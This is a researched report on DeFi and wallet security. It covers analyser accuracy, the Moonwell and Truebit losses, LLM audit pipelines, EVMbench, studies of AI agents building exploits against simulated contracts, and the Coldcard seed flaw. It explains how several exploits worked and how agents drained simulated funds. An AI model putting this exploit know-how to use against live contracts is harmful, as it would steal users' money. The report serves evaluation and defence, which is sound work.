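Chaliasos and colleagues tested five tools on 127 attacks that had cost DeFi services $2.3 billion. Only 32 of the attacks involved a type of bug that any of the tools was designed to find. The tools detected 11 of these, all involving reentrancy bugs. Timely use of the tools might have prevented about $150 million of the losses, or 6 per cent.

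The tools look poor overall but very good at reentrancy, where they caught 11 of 13 attacks. Slither alone detected all 11. The most common causes of the thefts were a missing rule or sanity check, which played a part in 42 attacks, and oracle manipulation, which played a part in 29. None of the five tools covered either. They did check for integer overflow, an arithmetic error, but it caused none of the attacks.

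Slither also reported reentrancy in 69 cases where reentrancy had played no part in the theft. If all of these reports were harmless, its precision for reentrancy was 14 per cent. The researchers didn't check them, but argue that most such reports must have been false or unexploitable, because the contracts held millions of dollars and attackers had a strong incentive to look for flaws. This is plausible, although an attacker who had already found another flaw would have had little need to exploit reentrancy as well.

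The tools detected vulnerabilities in about 9 per cent of cases, which Chaliasos and colleagues round down to 8. Hu and colleagues give the figure as 25 per cent, but that was the share of cases that fell within the tools' scope.

The study also estimates that tools that check written properties might have stopped 47 attacks that involved missing checks or faulty logic and caused losses of $1.1 billion. This is an upper limit, because the researchers counted attacks of a suitable type without running the tools, and someone would have had to write the right property before each attack. They also say that these tools and the automatic ones could together have prevented 75 attacks, which seems too high even as an upper limit. The 47 attacks plus the 11 detected ones make 58, and the total reaches 75 only if it includes attacks that the automatic tools should have detected but missed.

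The researchers also surveyed 27 developers and 22 auditors who worked with leading DeFi services. Of the auditors who rated the tools' usefulness, 38.1 per cent gave them 1 or 2 out of 5. The paper's text gives the share who answered 4 or 5 as 52.4 per cent, but its table gives 28.5 per cent. The higher figure matches the share who answered 3 or 4, so it is probably a mistake. Three quarters of the auditors spent no more than a fifth of their time on the tools. Developers cared more about missed bugs, while auditors, who have to sort through the reports, cared more about false alarms.

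### What newer studies found

*Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test, with 10,394 bugs of 40 types in 788 files. Three auditors helped label the bugs, which took 11 person-months. The eight tools, one of them commercial, missed about half the bugs, and none had precision above 10 per cent. Combining tools reduced the share of missed bugs to 29.3 per cent but increased the share of functions flagged by almost 37 percentage points.

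Abdelaziz and colleagues report much better results for reentrancy. They tested six tools on 95 contracts with the bug and 90 without it. The counts below are calculated from the error rates in their paper.

| Tool | Main method | Bugs missed, of 95 | False alarms, of 90 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | Static analysis | 1 | 16 | 1.3 seconds |
| Confuzzius | Fuzzing | 2 | 8 | 9.4 minutes |
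| Oyente | Symbolic execution | 3 | 24 | 8 seconds |
| Osiris | Symbolic execution | 3 | 26 | 2 minutes |
| Mythril | Symbolic execution | 76 | 6 | 12 minutes |
| Dlva | Machine learning | 93 | 11 | 2.5 seconds |

Slither's precision was about 85 per cent on this test, in which half of the contracts had the bug. If only one contract in 100 had it, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5 per cent. This helps to explain how one study can find the tools accurate while another finds many false alarms. The tools' performance also depends on the type of bug. None of the six did well at finding contracts that let a stranger destroy them. In 2017 this kind of bug let a stranger destroy a library contract used by Parity wallets, permanently freezing about 500,000 ether.

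Abdelaziz and colleagues also surveyed 150 developers and auditors. Of these, 70 per cent named false alarms as a barrier to trusting the tools. More than two thirds wanted results within ten minutes, but Mythril takes longer than that on average.

Analysers sometimes can't process a contract at all. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small test with 32 contracts into which a language model had inserted bugs. Three static tools, including Slither, all failed to analyse 13 of them. On the other 19, Slither raised no false alarms and found 11 bugs, a recall of 57.9 per cent. That is about a third of the bugs across all 32 contracts. A developer who sees no warnings should therefore check that the tool finished its analysis.

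Slither takes about a second and finds most reentrancy bugs, so it is worth running after every change. Hu and colleagues cite a price of $70,000 to $150,000 or more for a human audit of a medium-sized DeFi service, and it makes sense to fix the obvious errors before paying for one. But a lack of warnings is weak evidence that a contract is safe, as the loss at Moonwell illustrates.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

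Moonwell is a lending service whose borrowers deposit crypto assets as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. One accepted asset is cbETH, a token that Coinbase issues against staked ether. In February 2026, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether because of accumulated rewards, so its dollar price was

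1.12 × the price of ether (about $1,960) ≈ $2,200.

On 15 February, Moonwell adopted new oracle settings that left out the multiplication. The oracle returned 1.12, and the lending contracts treated this as a price of $1.12.

Automated traders began liquidating loans in the same block of transactions, according to Rekt's anonymous account, *Moonwell*. They took 1,096 cbETH by repaying about a dollar of debt for each token. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) puts the liquidated borrowers' net losses at about $2.68 million, spread across some 181 people.

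Moonwell's risk manager noticed the problem within four minutes and almost completely stopped new borrowing of cbETH. But liquidations continued, because correcting the oracle error required a vote and an enforced delay that together took five days, as Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports. The same kind of delay might have saved Drift Protocol from a malicious change.

The record of the code change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and many people blamed the model. Rekt also blames it, but its own list of Claude's contributions doesn't include the faulty price setting. Claude had improved the handling of negative numbers, prevented some duplicate deployments, removed an unused line and strengthened a test, so it is unclear whether the model or the human developer made the mistake. Neither noticed it, nor did GitHub's Copilot, which reviewed all four changed files and left four comments.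 Human reviewers approved the change, as did Moonwell's token holders, with 99.1 per cent of the votes cast in favour.

A static analyser had little chance of catching the use of an exchange rate where the lending contracts needed a dollar price, because both are numbers and the code didn't specify which one was required. The test that Claude strengthened checked that the price was above zero, so the exchange rate of 1.12 passed.

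An integration test runs the parts of a system together. Here, it could have applied the new settings to a copy of the live network, read the oracle's price for every asset, and compared it with an independent source. It would have shown cbETH at $1.12 against a market price of about $2,200. The price was off by a factor of almost 2,000, so even a test that allowed 50% errors would have caught it. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy said that such tests catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that Claude could have written the test.

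After the loss, Ohtamaa also gave Claude the code change and asked which oracle address was wrong and why. Because the question gave away that an oracle address was wrong, the test couldn't show whether Claude would have found the mistake in an ordinary review.

Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to Claude's involvement, later softened his criticism. He thought a senior developer could have made the same error, and he faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. This seems fair, since a missing multiplication is an ordinary mistake and Moonwell had good reason to expect trouble from its oracles. In November 2025, one had valued a token called wrsETH at 1,649,934 ether, which led to $3.7 million in unpaid loans.

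A test before launch might not have prevented the November loss, because that price went wrong after a theft from another service, Balancer, had disrupted the market. The contract would have had to reject absurd prices while running. But both checks require someone to decide in advance what a reasonable price is.

### Truebit's unpublished code

The $26 million theft from Truebit, a service that performs computations for Ethereum contracts, involved a kind of bug that the older tools look for. On 8 January 2026, an attacker exploited an integer overflow in the contract that bought and sold Truebit's token, TRU. Ethereum stores whole numbers up to 2<sup>256</sup> − 1, and a sum that exceeds this limit starts again from zero. Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has checked for this by default since version 0.8, but Truebit's contract used version 0.6.10.

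BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) reconstructs the price of buying *a* tokens, where *R* is the contract's reserve of ether and *S* is the number of tokens in existence:

price = (100*a*²*R* + 200*aRS*) ÷ 25*S*².

The formula makes large purchases very expensive. The attacker asked for about 240 million tokens when 162 million existed and the reserve was about 8,540 ether. This should have cost about 177,000 ether. But the attacker had chosen an amount that pushed the sum of the two terms in brackets slightly over the limit. The sum wrapped around to near zero, and after the division the contract rounded the price down to zero.

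The attacker then sold the tokens back to the contract, which paid sellers a proportional share of its reserve. The new tokens made up about 60 per cent of the enlarged supply, so the contract paid 5,105 ether. Further rounds in the same transaction brought the total to 8,535 ether, almost the entire reserve.

The developers evidently knew about overflows, since the contract checked its multiplications for them, but according to ChainCatcher it did not check the addition of the two terms. A person reading the code could easily miss one unprotected addition among many protected operations, whereas an analyser checks each operation in the same way. An obvious tool to try would have been Osiris, which specialises in such errors and did best at finding them in Abdelaziz and colleagues' tests. It might still have missed this one, but the developers would have had only one contract's warnings to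 check. An outsider scanning the whole blockchain would have had far more, because the tools that Durieux and colleagues tested reported arithmetic problems in 79 per cent of contracts.

Truebit never published the contract's source code, so outsiders couldn't check it with tools like Slither that need the source. But anyone could download the compiled code from the blockchain. BlockSec recovered the pricing formula using a decompiler, which turns compiled code back into a readable form.

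Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports that the analytics company Chainalysis identified thefts from five services whose vulnerable contracts had no verified public source code. We can't tell from five cases whether such contracts are robbed more often than others without knowing how many there are and how much they hold. But language models can now search decompiled code for arithmetic errors and missing checks much faster than people can, so keeping the source private gives less protection than it used to.

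## How well do language models find and exploit smart-contract bugs?

In autumn 2026, a typical AI agent found 45 per cent of the serious bugs that human auditors had reported in the same Solidity code, about twice the share in June. Language models can also write programs that exploit a bug to take money. This level of ability is more useful to a thief than to an auditor, because a thief needs only one success.

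### From a single prompt to a pipeline

The simplest AI audit is one request with the code attached. *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints such a prompt in full. It tells the model that it is a smart-contract auditor and asks for a set number of the most severe bugs, each of which must be exploitable in the real world and profitable for an attacker. The model has to name the function, describe the bug and give its reasoning, or return an empty list. The prompt also restricts it to six kinds of bug, including integer overflow, faulty access control and the very broad "wrong logic", so a model that follows the prompt will leave out any bug it can't fit into one of them.

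A checklist makes the model go through known types of bugs one at a time. Some tools run a conventional security scanner and then ask the model which of the scanner's warnings matter.

Hu and colleagues built Heimdallr, a pipeline that divides the audit into stages. It first uses Slither to map which functions call each other or share stored data, then groups closely connected functions into batches small enough for a model to read at once. The model picks out suspicious functions, retrieves notes on similar past attacks and re-examines the code under hostile assumptions, such as that the attacker can borrow almost unlimited money or that an outside contract returns false data. Where the arithmetic is delicate, the model translates it into equations, and a conventional solver searches for inputs that give a bad result. Heimdallr also checks whether two minor flaws could combine into a serious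 attack.

The last stage tries to reject each finding. It discards flaws that a safeguard elsewhere in the code already blocks, merges duplicates, and removes attacks that would require, say, an administrator's stolen key. Other pipelines search many parts of the code in parallel and try to prove each finding before they report it, for example by running the attack on a private copy of the blockchain.

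In November 2025, an attacker stole $128 million from the trading service Balancer by repeating a tiny rounding error through more than 65 small swaps in one transaction. The researchers later ran Heimdallr on the code. The model flagged the rounding but struggled with the arithmetic. The solver then showed that amounts of 8 or 9 wei, the smallest unit of ether, caused large errors when repeated, and a later stage assembled the whole attack.

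### False alarms in earlier tools

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues compared the AI tool Heimdallr with three earlier ones on 80 DeFi projects. Thieves had robbed 50 of them, and the other 30 came from public audit contests, in which independent auditors compete for rewards. On the robbed projects, GPTScan found 5.5 per cent of the flaws, LLMSmartAudit 9.7 per cent and Hound 20 per cent. The researchers could also use the contest projects to estimate false alarms, because many people had already searched that code.

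| Tool, on 30 contest projects | Known bugs found | Reports that were false alarms | Cost per 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScan | 1.4% | 97.5% | $8.25 |
| LLMSmartAudit | 31.4% | 99.0% | $1.26 |
| Hound | 0.6% | 80.2% | $9.60 |
| Heimdallr, without its last stage | 92.5% | 76.8% | – |
| Heimdallr, complete | 78.9% | 47.4% | $2.31 |

A developer using LLMSmartAudit would have had to read about 100 reports to find one real bug. These results come from older models, though. GPTScan ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old.

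Heimdallr's figures come from its developers and should be read with some caution. The paper's summary pairs the 92 per cent detection rate with the $2.31 cost, but the tool reached that rate only without its last stage, when three quarters of its reports were false. The researchers rechecked Heimdallr's apparent false alarms by hand and counted those that turned out to be real bugs, but they do not describe doing the same for rival tools. Heimdallr's notes on past attacks draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public archive of exploits. Thirty of the 50 robbed projects came from a benchmark based on the same archive, so the tool may have been able to look up some of the answers.

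The comparison of Heimdallr with and without its last stage is more reliable, because both versions used the same model and test. The last stage, which rejects doubtful findings, cut the share of false alarms from 77 to 47 per cent but also lowered recall by about 14 percentage points. Of the real bugs it rejected, 92 per cent were of medium or low severity and none was critical. Most development teams would probably accept that trade-off, though a team about to put $400 million into a contract might prefer to read the unfiltered list.

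### Dedaub's eight audits

Dedaub, a company that audits smart contracts, compared newer models with its own staff, and Mansouri published the results in *AI Smart Contract Audit* on 27 November 2026. The company had AI agents audit the code from eight audits it had already completed, without giving them the reports. Six of the projects were written in Solidity, one was written in Move, a language used on the Sui blockchain, and one was for the TON blockchain. They ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000. Each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days, and together the reports listed 61 serious bugs (those rated critical, high or medium).

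The agents ranged from a flagship model with one short prompt to Dedaub's own pipelines. Another AI system matched the agents' findings with the human reports. Dedaub's staff sorted through each agent's ten most severe findings per project and manually reviewed all those rated medium or above. They ran the experiment in June and again about four months later with newer models.

On the six Solidity projects, which had 22 serious bugs, the median agent found 45 per cent in the second run, up from 23 per cent in June. At least one agent found 73 per cent of them, up from 59 per cent. The results across all eight projects were lower:

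| Severity | Bugs in the human reports | Found by at least one agent | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| High | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 38% |
| All | 61 | 32 | 52% |

Mansouri says the medium-severity bugs the agents missed tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. Older analysers are weak in the same areas. The programming language may also explain part of the gap, because 28 of the 61 bugs were in the Move project. The agents found only nine of those, though that was three times as many as in June.

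The improvement came mostly from the models. In the second run, a single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra beat every pipeline from the June run. Pipelines still helped. The best one found 60 per cent of the Solidity bugs, compared with 45 per cent for a plain model, though its figure is less certain because Dedaub reran it on only four of the six Solidity projects. It also cost about $756 per 10,000 lines, compared with $13 to $22 for the single prompt.

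Even $756 is much less than the price of a human audit. Hu and colleagues put that price at about $2,500 per 1,000 lines, which would be $25,000 for 10,000 lines at the same rate. The AI figure doesn't include the time someone has to spend reading the results.

The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium severity. On average, a list of ten top findings included 4.5 that were already in the human report and 1.1 that were serious and new. The agents rated the rest as minor or informational.

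These counts allow a rough estimate of how many serious bugs both the agents and the human auditors missed. The agents found 48, and the auditors had already found 32 of those, or two thirds. If the auditors also found two thirds of all the serious bugs in the code, and they found 61, the total is about 92. The two groups found 77 between them, which leaves about 15 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because a bug that is hard for a model to find is often hard for a person too.

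Dedaub has a commercial interest in concluding that companies still need human auditors, and Mansouri does conclude that AI shouldn't audit a contract alone. But the article also reports the 16 bugs that Dedaub's own staff missed. The test's design has more serious limits. The sample was so small that one bug changes the Solidity figures by 4.5 percentage points, and Dedaub ran each agent only once. Its auditors now use AI but did the original audits without it, so the test doesn't show how well people and models perform together. The audits were also old, and if any of the reports were public, a model may have seen them in training.

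### The chance of finding every bug

A recall of 45 per cent gives a poor chance of a complete audit. Dedaub's Solidity projects had an average of 3.7 serious bugs each, so suppose a contract has four and an agent has a 45 per cent chance of finding each one. If the four chances are independent, the agent finds all of them with probability

0.45<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 per cent. At 73 per cent, the figure for all the agents together, the probability is 0.73<sup>4</sup>, or about 28 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of finding all four would need a recall of more than 97 per cent.

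Real bugs differ in difficulty, which can lower the chance of finding them all. If the agent has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of two obvious bugs and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of two subtle ones, its average recall is still 45 per cent, but its chance of finding all four falls to 0.6 per cent. The chance of finding every bug could also be higher, since an agent that understands one project well may find all of its bugs and do badly on another. Either way, an AI report that lists no further bugs is weak evidence that none remain, as the Coldcard case showed.

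### EVMbench and its critics

Outsiders can't repeat Dedaub's test unless they have the same code and reports. Anyone can test a model on a shared set of contracts using EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It launched with 120 severe bugs from 40 audits, most of them contests on the platform Code4rena.

The benchmark has three modes. In detect mode, an agent reads a project and writes a report, and another language model judges whether the report contains each known bug. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) explains that, to count, a reported bug must involve the same flaw as the known one, in the same part of the code, with the same fix. In patch mode, the agent edits the code so that the attack fails but the project's original tests still pass. In exploit mode, the agent attacks contracts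 on a private blockchain, and a program checks whether the agent has taken the money.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for detecting bugs, at 45.6 per cent, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest scores for patching them, at 41.5 per cent, and exploiting them, at 72 per cent. The exploit mode uses only 24 selected bugs, which is how a model could seem to exploit more bugs than it could find. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* wrongly presents the 72 per cent as a share of all the vulnerabilities.

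OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives another reason for the difference. In exploit mode, an agent has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, but in detect mode agents sometimes stop after finding one bug. Hints about which mechanism was broken also made a large difference. With them, GPT-5.2 patched 90.2 per cent of the bugs, and the benchmark's developers concluded from this that finding a bug is harder than fixing or exploiting it.

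*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the detect and exploit tests in March with more combinations of models and agent software. Claude Opus 4.6 again found the most bugs (47.5 per cent), but most other rankings were unstable. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth at detecting bugs and tenth at exploiting them. GPT-5.3-Codex, the exploit leader at launch, scored at most 49.7 per cent this time, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 61.1 per cent. Changing the software around a model moved its detection score by up to five percentage points. Most combinations had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

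In one project, no agent found either of two bugs in the code that checks signatures, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the faulty mechanism as secure. A developer who read that assessment might have checked the code less carefully than they would have without it.

In April, Nethermind, which sells audits, reported a detection score of 67 per cent for its AuditAgent. It ran the tool on all 40 projects and counted only findings that had passed its filter. Three of the projects were already in the company's internal benchmark, so its developers may have used them to improve the tool. EVMbench also doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that reported almost every line as a bug could score well. All these scores predate the models in Dedaub's second run.

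The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) raised two objections to EVMbench, one of which is that the models may have learned the answers in training. Most of the bugs came from public contest reports from 2024 and 2025, and the training data ran to May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. EVMbench cuts the agents off from the web during the test, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

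The other objection is that at least four of the bugs don't exist. To reduce the problem of leaked answers, OpenZeppelin reviewed only audits from after August 2025. All four disputed bugs were in contracts for Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments:

- A supposed reentrancy bug lets an attacker make repeated withdrawals. Every repetition still reduces the attacker's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the balance runs out.
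- A signed payment voucher can supposedly be used again on another network. The signature covers the network's identity, so other networks would reject it.
- A subtraction supposedly wraps around to a huge number. The contract uses a version of Solidity that stops the transaction when this happens.
- A trader can supposedly cancel an order twice and collect two refunds. The first cancellation erases the trader's address from the order, and the second then fails a check.

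The explanations are convincing and specific enough for another auditor to check against the code. An agent that correctly ignored all four bugs would lose 3.3 percentage points, enough to change its rank. But four errors in 120 are too few to explain why the best models missed more than half of the bugs. The errors also create a problem for the benchmark, because the bugs least likely to have leaked into training are the ones with doubtful labels.

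OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied directly. Its announcement now lists 117 bugs and an exploit score of 71.0 per cent, but doesn't explain the changes. It removed three bugs, although OpenZeppelin had disputed four.

To avoid leaked answers, Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they used. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade, or 65 per cent, which was better than its score on EVMbench. Memory therefore can't account for most of its ability. Leaks may still have affected the EVMbench scores, and the comparison can't rule this out because the two sets of bugs differ in difficulty. Six of the flaws were clear errors in a single function, and nearly every agent found them. No agent found four others. The hardest cases typically involved several contracts or assumptions about an outside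 service.

### From finding a bug to taking the money

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study, carried out with Anthropic, of how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and recreated each one on a simulated blockchain as it had been before the theft. An agent received the contract's source code and information such as its balances, and had an hour to write a working exploit. It succeeded if it ended with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's own currency than it started with.

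Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Many of the real thefts were old enough for the models to have read about them. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or 56 per cent, of the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, taking $4.6 million in simulated funds. Two of those contracts accounted for 92 per cent of that money.

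Agents can also take different amounts from the same bug. On a token called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Claude went on to attack every trading pool that held the token.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits on their own. This claim can apply only to thefts that exploit a contract's code, because they left out thefts through stolen keys or deception, which cause most of the losses.

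The researchers then looked for unknown flaws. From 9.4 million contracts recently launched on Binance's blockchain, they selected 2,849 tokens with published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation.

One flaw was in a function meant to calculate a holder's rewards without changing anything. The developers had left out the word `view`, which makes a function read-only, so every call credited the caller with extra tokens. The agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens. The other flaw was in a service for launching tokens. If a token's creator hadn't said who should receive its trading fees, anyone could name their own address and collect them. Four days after the agent found this flaw, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000.

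In October 2025, scanning all 2,849 contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The two exploits brought in an average of $1,847 and cost $1,738 each to find, leaving a profit of $109 per exploit, a poor return for the work of building such a system. But over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70 per cent. If the cost of the whole scan fell by that much, the profit per exploit would rise to about $1,300.

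Later models did much better. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 partly because it was so good at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 12 contracts whose exploits had become public since the start of that year. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Only one other model could exploit the Truebit contract, whose pricing formula overflowed.

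In that test, the amount of money the best Claude models took had been doubling every 0.7 months. That rate depends heavily on a few contracts that held a lot of money. It also can't continue on the same test, because once a model has exploited every contract, it can gain only the money it failed to take from them.

These results seem to contradict those of Peng and colleagues, whose five agents made no profit in any of 110 attempts to exploit the bugs behind the 22 recent thefts. The agents had six hours per attempt. Some spent most of that time reading code and looking up data without settling on a plan. Others gave up after several failed transactions, or couldn't link the loans, approvals and trades that the attack needed.

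The set-up probably explains much of the difference. The Anthropic study gave agents a million units of the blockchain's currency, much of the necessary information and eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made their agents find the information and obtain the tokens themselves. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, whose predecessor had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts under the Anthropic study's easier conditions. The zero therefore describes those agents in that set-up, and relying on it would be risky for a contract's owner, because a thief can give an agent the same help as the Anthropic study did.

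### Why a thief needs only one bug

Mansouri compares an audit with a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty hunter, like a thief, can look for any serious bug in any project, whereas an auditor has to find as many bugs as possible in one project and judge whether it is ready to use.

Take the contract with four bugs again, and give the thief the same agent as the auditor. The chance that the agent finds at least one bug is

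1 − 0.55<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.91.

So the same agent has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one bug for a thief to try, but a 4 per cent chance of finding every bug for an auditor. Finding a bug doesn't guarantee a theft, since some serious bugs only freeze money or depend on rare conditions. But a thief who fails can try another contract for about a dollar.

False alarms are also much less of a problem for a thief than for an auditor. An agent can try each suspected bug in a simulation, and the thief needs to look only at the attempts that make money. An auditor can use the same method to confirm a bug, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out. In the test by Peng and colleagues, all 110 failed attempts were against flaws that real thieves had already exploited.

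Auditors do have an advantage over attackers, because they can search the code before the contract holds any money and can consult its documentation and developers. Hu and colleagues report that Heimdallr found three critical flaws in an upgrade to a service holding more than $400 million, and that the team fixed them before launch. Fixing a bug early stops every future thief from exploiting it, so a defender's scan can be worth far more than it costs.

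### Is AI making DeFi less safe?

People disagreed during 2026 about whether cheap, capable models had made DeFi unsafe. Those who thought so pointed first to the exploit studies. Xiao and colleagues expect the time between a contract's launch and its first attack to keep shrinking, leaving developers less time to find and fix mistakes. Cheng and colleagues expect that building exploits will require far less expertise once models like Mythos Preview become widely available.

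Theft figures also fit this view. TRM Labs counted more than twice as many hacks in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while the total loss fell by more than half. One would expect this pattern if it had become worthwhile to search small contracts that skilled thieves used to ignore.

Peng and colleagues, however, found agents that could recognise many flaws but exploit none of them without help. Contract bugs also caused only about 12 per cent of losses in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hacken, so even a perfect AI auditor would not have prevented most of the damage. Developers can buy the same models as thieves, which should make new contracts safer even if old ones become more exposed.

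There is very little forensic evidence about whether attackers have used AI. A blockchain records the transactions in a theft, but an exploit written by a model can look exactly like one written by a person. The ledger doesn't show, for example, whether the attacker who took the $1,000 in trading fees used AI or just read the code. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the thief's computer or the AI company's records.

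The rise in the number of hacks could have other causes too, such as more contracts to attack or more thorough counting. Still, some thieves are probably using these tools, given how little a scan costs and how well the models do in simulation. The studies support the claim that an exposed contract is in more danger than it was a year ago, but they don't show what share of 2026's thefts would have failed without AI.

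### How long an audit stays valid

An audit applies to one version of the code, with the settings and outside services the auditors examined, and a change to any of these can make its conclusions wrong. Moonwell's loss began with new oracle settings, so an earlier audit of its lending contracts could not have ruled it out.

An audit also becomes weaker evidence over time, even if the code stays the same, because the tools for finding bugs improve. In Dedaub's test, the typical agent found about five of the 22 Solidity bugs in June and about ten in the same code some four months later, so a clean AI scan from June would have meant much less by October. Human audits weaken too, because thieves can use new models to look for bugs the auditors missed. Dedaub's agents found 16 such bugs in professionally reviewed code.

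AI scans are worth repeating after every change and whenever a clearly better model becomes available. Scanning a 10,000-line project every month would cost $264 a year at $22 per scan, and someone would also have to check the findings. The expensive pipelines and human auditors are better kept for major changes and for contracts that hold a lot of money. However, a new scan helps only if someone can act on the results. Some contracts can't be paused or changed, so if a scan finds a bug in one, the owners may have to ask users to withdraw their money before a thief finds the bug too.

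## Why did AI review miss the Coldcard key-generation flaw?

From March 2021 until July 2026, Coldcard hardware wallets created seed phrases with a predictable software generator, although each device contained a working hardware generator. At least 15 reviews missed the mistake, and AI tools did no better than people. The reviewers confirmed that the firmware contained good code for producing random numbers, but they didn't check whether the wallet used that code to create seeds.

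### How a setting of zero switched on the wrong generator

A hardware random-number generator measures physical noise, so nobody can recompute its output. In 2021, Coinkite moved the Coldcard to libNgU, a library that lets small devices use the same signature code as bitcoin's main software. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) defends that choice but says the company integrated the library wrongly. After the move, the Coldcard created seeds using libNgU's random-number function, which was supposed to get its numbers from the hardware generator.

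The mistake involved three pieces of code. The Coldcard's configuration set `MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG` to zero, which made the build include the software random-number generator from MicroPython, the compact version of Python that the device runs. The developer wanted to leave out all of MicroPython's random-number code because the Coldcard had its own, and thought zero would do that.

libNgU contained a safeguard that should have stopped the build at this point. But it checked only whether the setting existed, and a setting of zero does exist. libNgU then needed a function called `rng_get`. The Coldcard's hardware code offered its functions under other names, according to Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by engineers at a financial technology company. The linker, the program that joins compiled components together, therefore connected libNgU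 to MicroPython's software version. The build finished without an error.

A software generator computes a long sequence from a few starting values, so anyone with the same values gets the same sequence. On the Coldcard, those values came from the chip's identification number and its clocks. libNgU mixed the generator's output with that of a second generator, but Citadel21's *The Paranoid Wallet* explains that the second one started from constants in the source code that were identical on every Coldcard. The wallet then hashed the mixture, which made it look more random but did not increase the number of possible seeds. A built-in health check rejected repeated outputs, and the software generator passed because it rarely repeats an output.

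### Eighteen minutes instead of forever

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a key is. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker may need. Coinkite aimed for 128 bits but estimates that seeds from the Mk2 and Mk3 models had only about 40, which leaves roughly 1.1 trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible seeds. At an assumed billion guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in about 18 minutes.

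| Entropy | Possible seeds | Time to try all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 72 bits | 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 150,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |

A billion guesses a second is fast, because the standard method for turning a seed phrase into keys deliberately repeats a slow calculation 2,048 times. But at a million guesses a second, the search would still take only 13 days, and the thief could divide it among many computers.

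To test a guessed seed phrase, the thief computes its bitcoin addresses and looks for them on the public ledger. An address with money in it is enough to confirm the guess, so *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* (Roberts, 2026) incorrectly states that the thieves needed a sample seed phrase to guess the others.

The figure of 40 bits is uncertain. Block calculates that there are at most 2<sup>40.7</sup> possibilities for an attacker who knows the chip's identification number and how often the device had already used the generator, but not the state of its clocks. However, two of the three clock values may always have been the same when a Mk2 or Mk3 started up, though Block had not confirmed this on real devices when it published its analysis. If they were, even an attacker who knew only how often the device had used the generator would face at most 2<sup>32</sup> possibilities.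 This would help explain how thieves could empty thousands of strangers' wallets.

The newer Mk4, Mk5 and Q models added random data from two security chips, but the firmware kept only 32 bits of it. Coinkite estimates their total entropy at about 72 bits, including the uncertainty about the clocks. An attacker who could work out the clock values and the earlier use of the generator would face no more than 2<sup>32</sup> candidates, so the 150,000 years in the table offers owners of these models little reassurance.

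### What the thieves took

Between 01:10 and 01:51 UTC on 30 July 2026, someone moved 1,082.65 bitcoin, worth about $70 million, out of 1,195 addresses. *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, by WuBlockchain, describes three more waves of suspected thefts, the last on 3 August.

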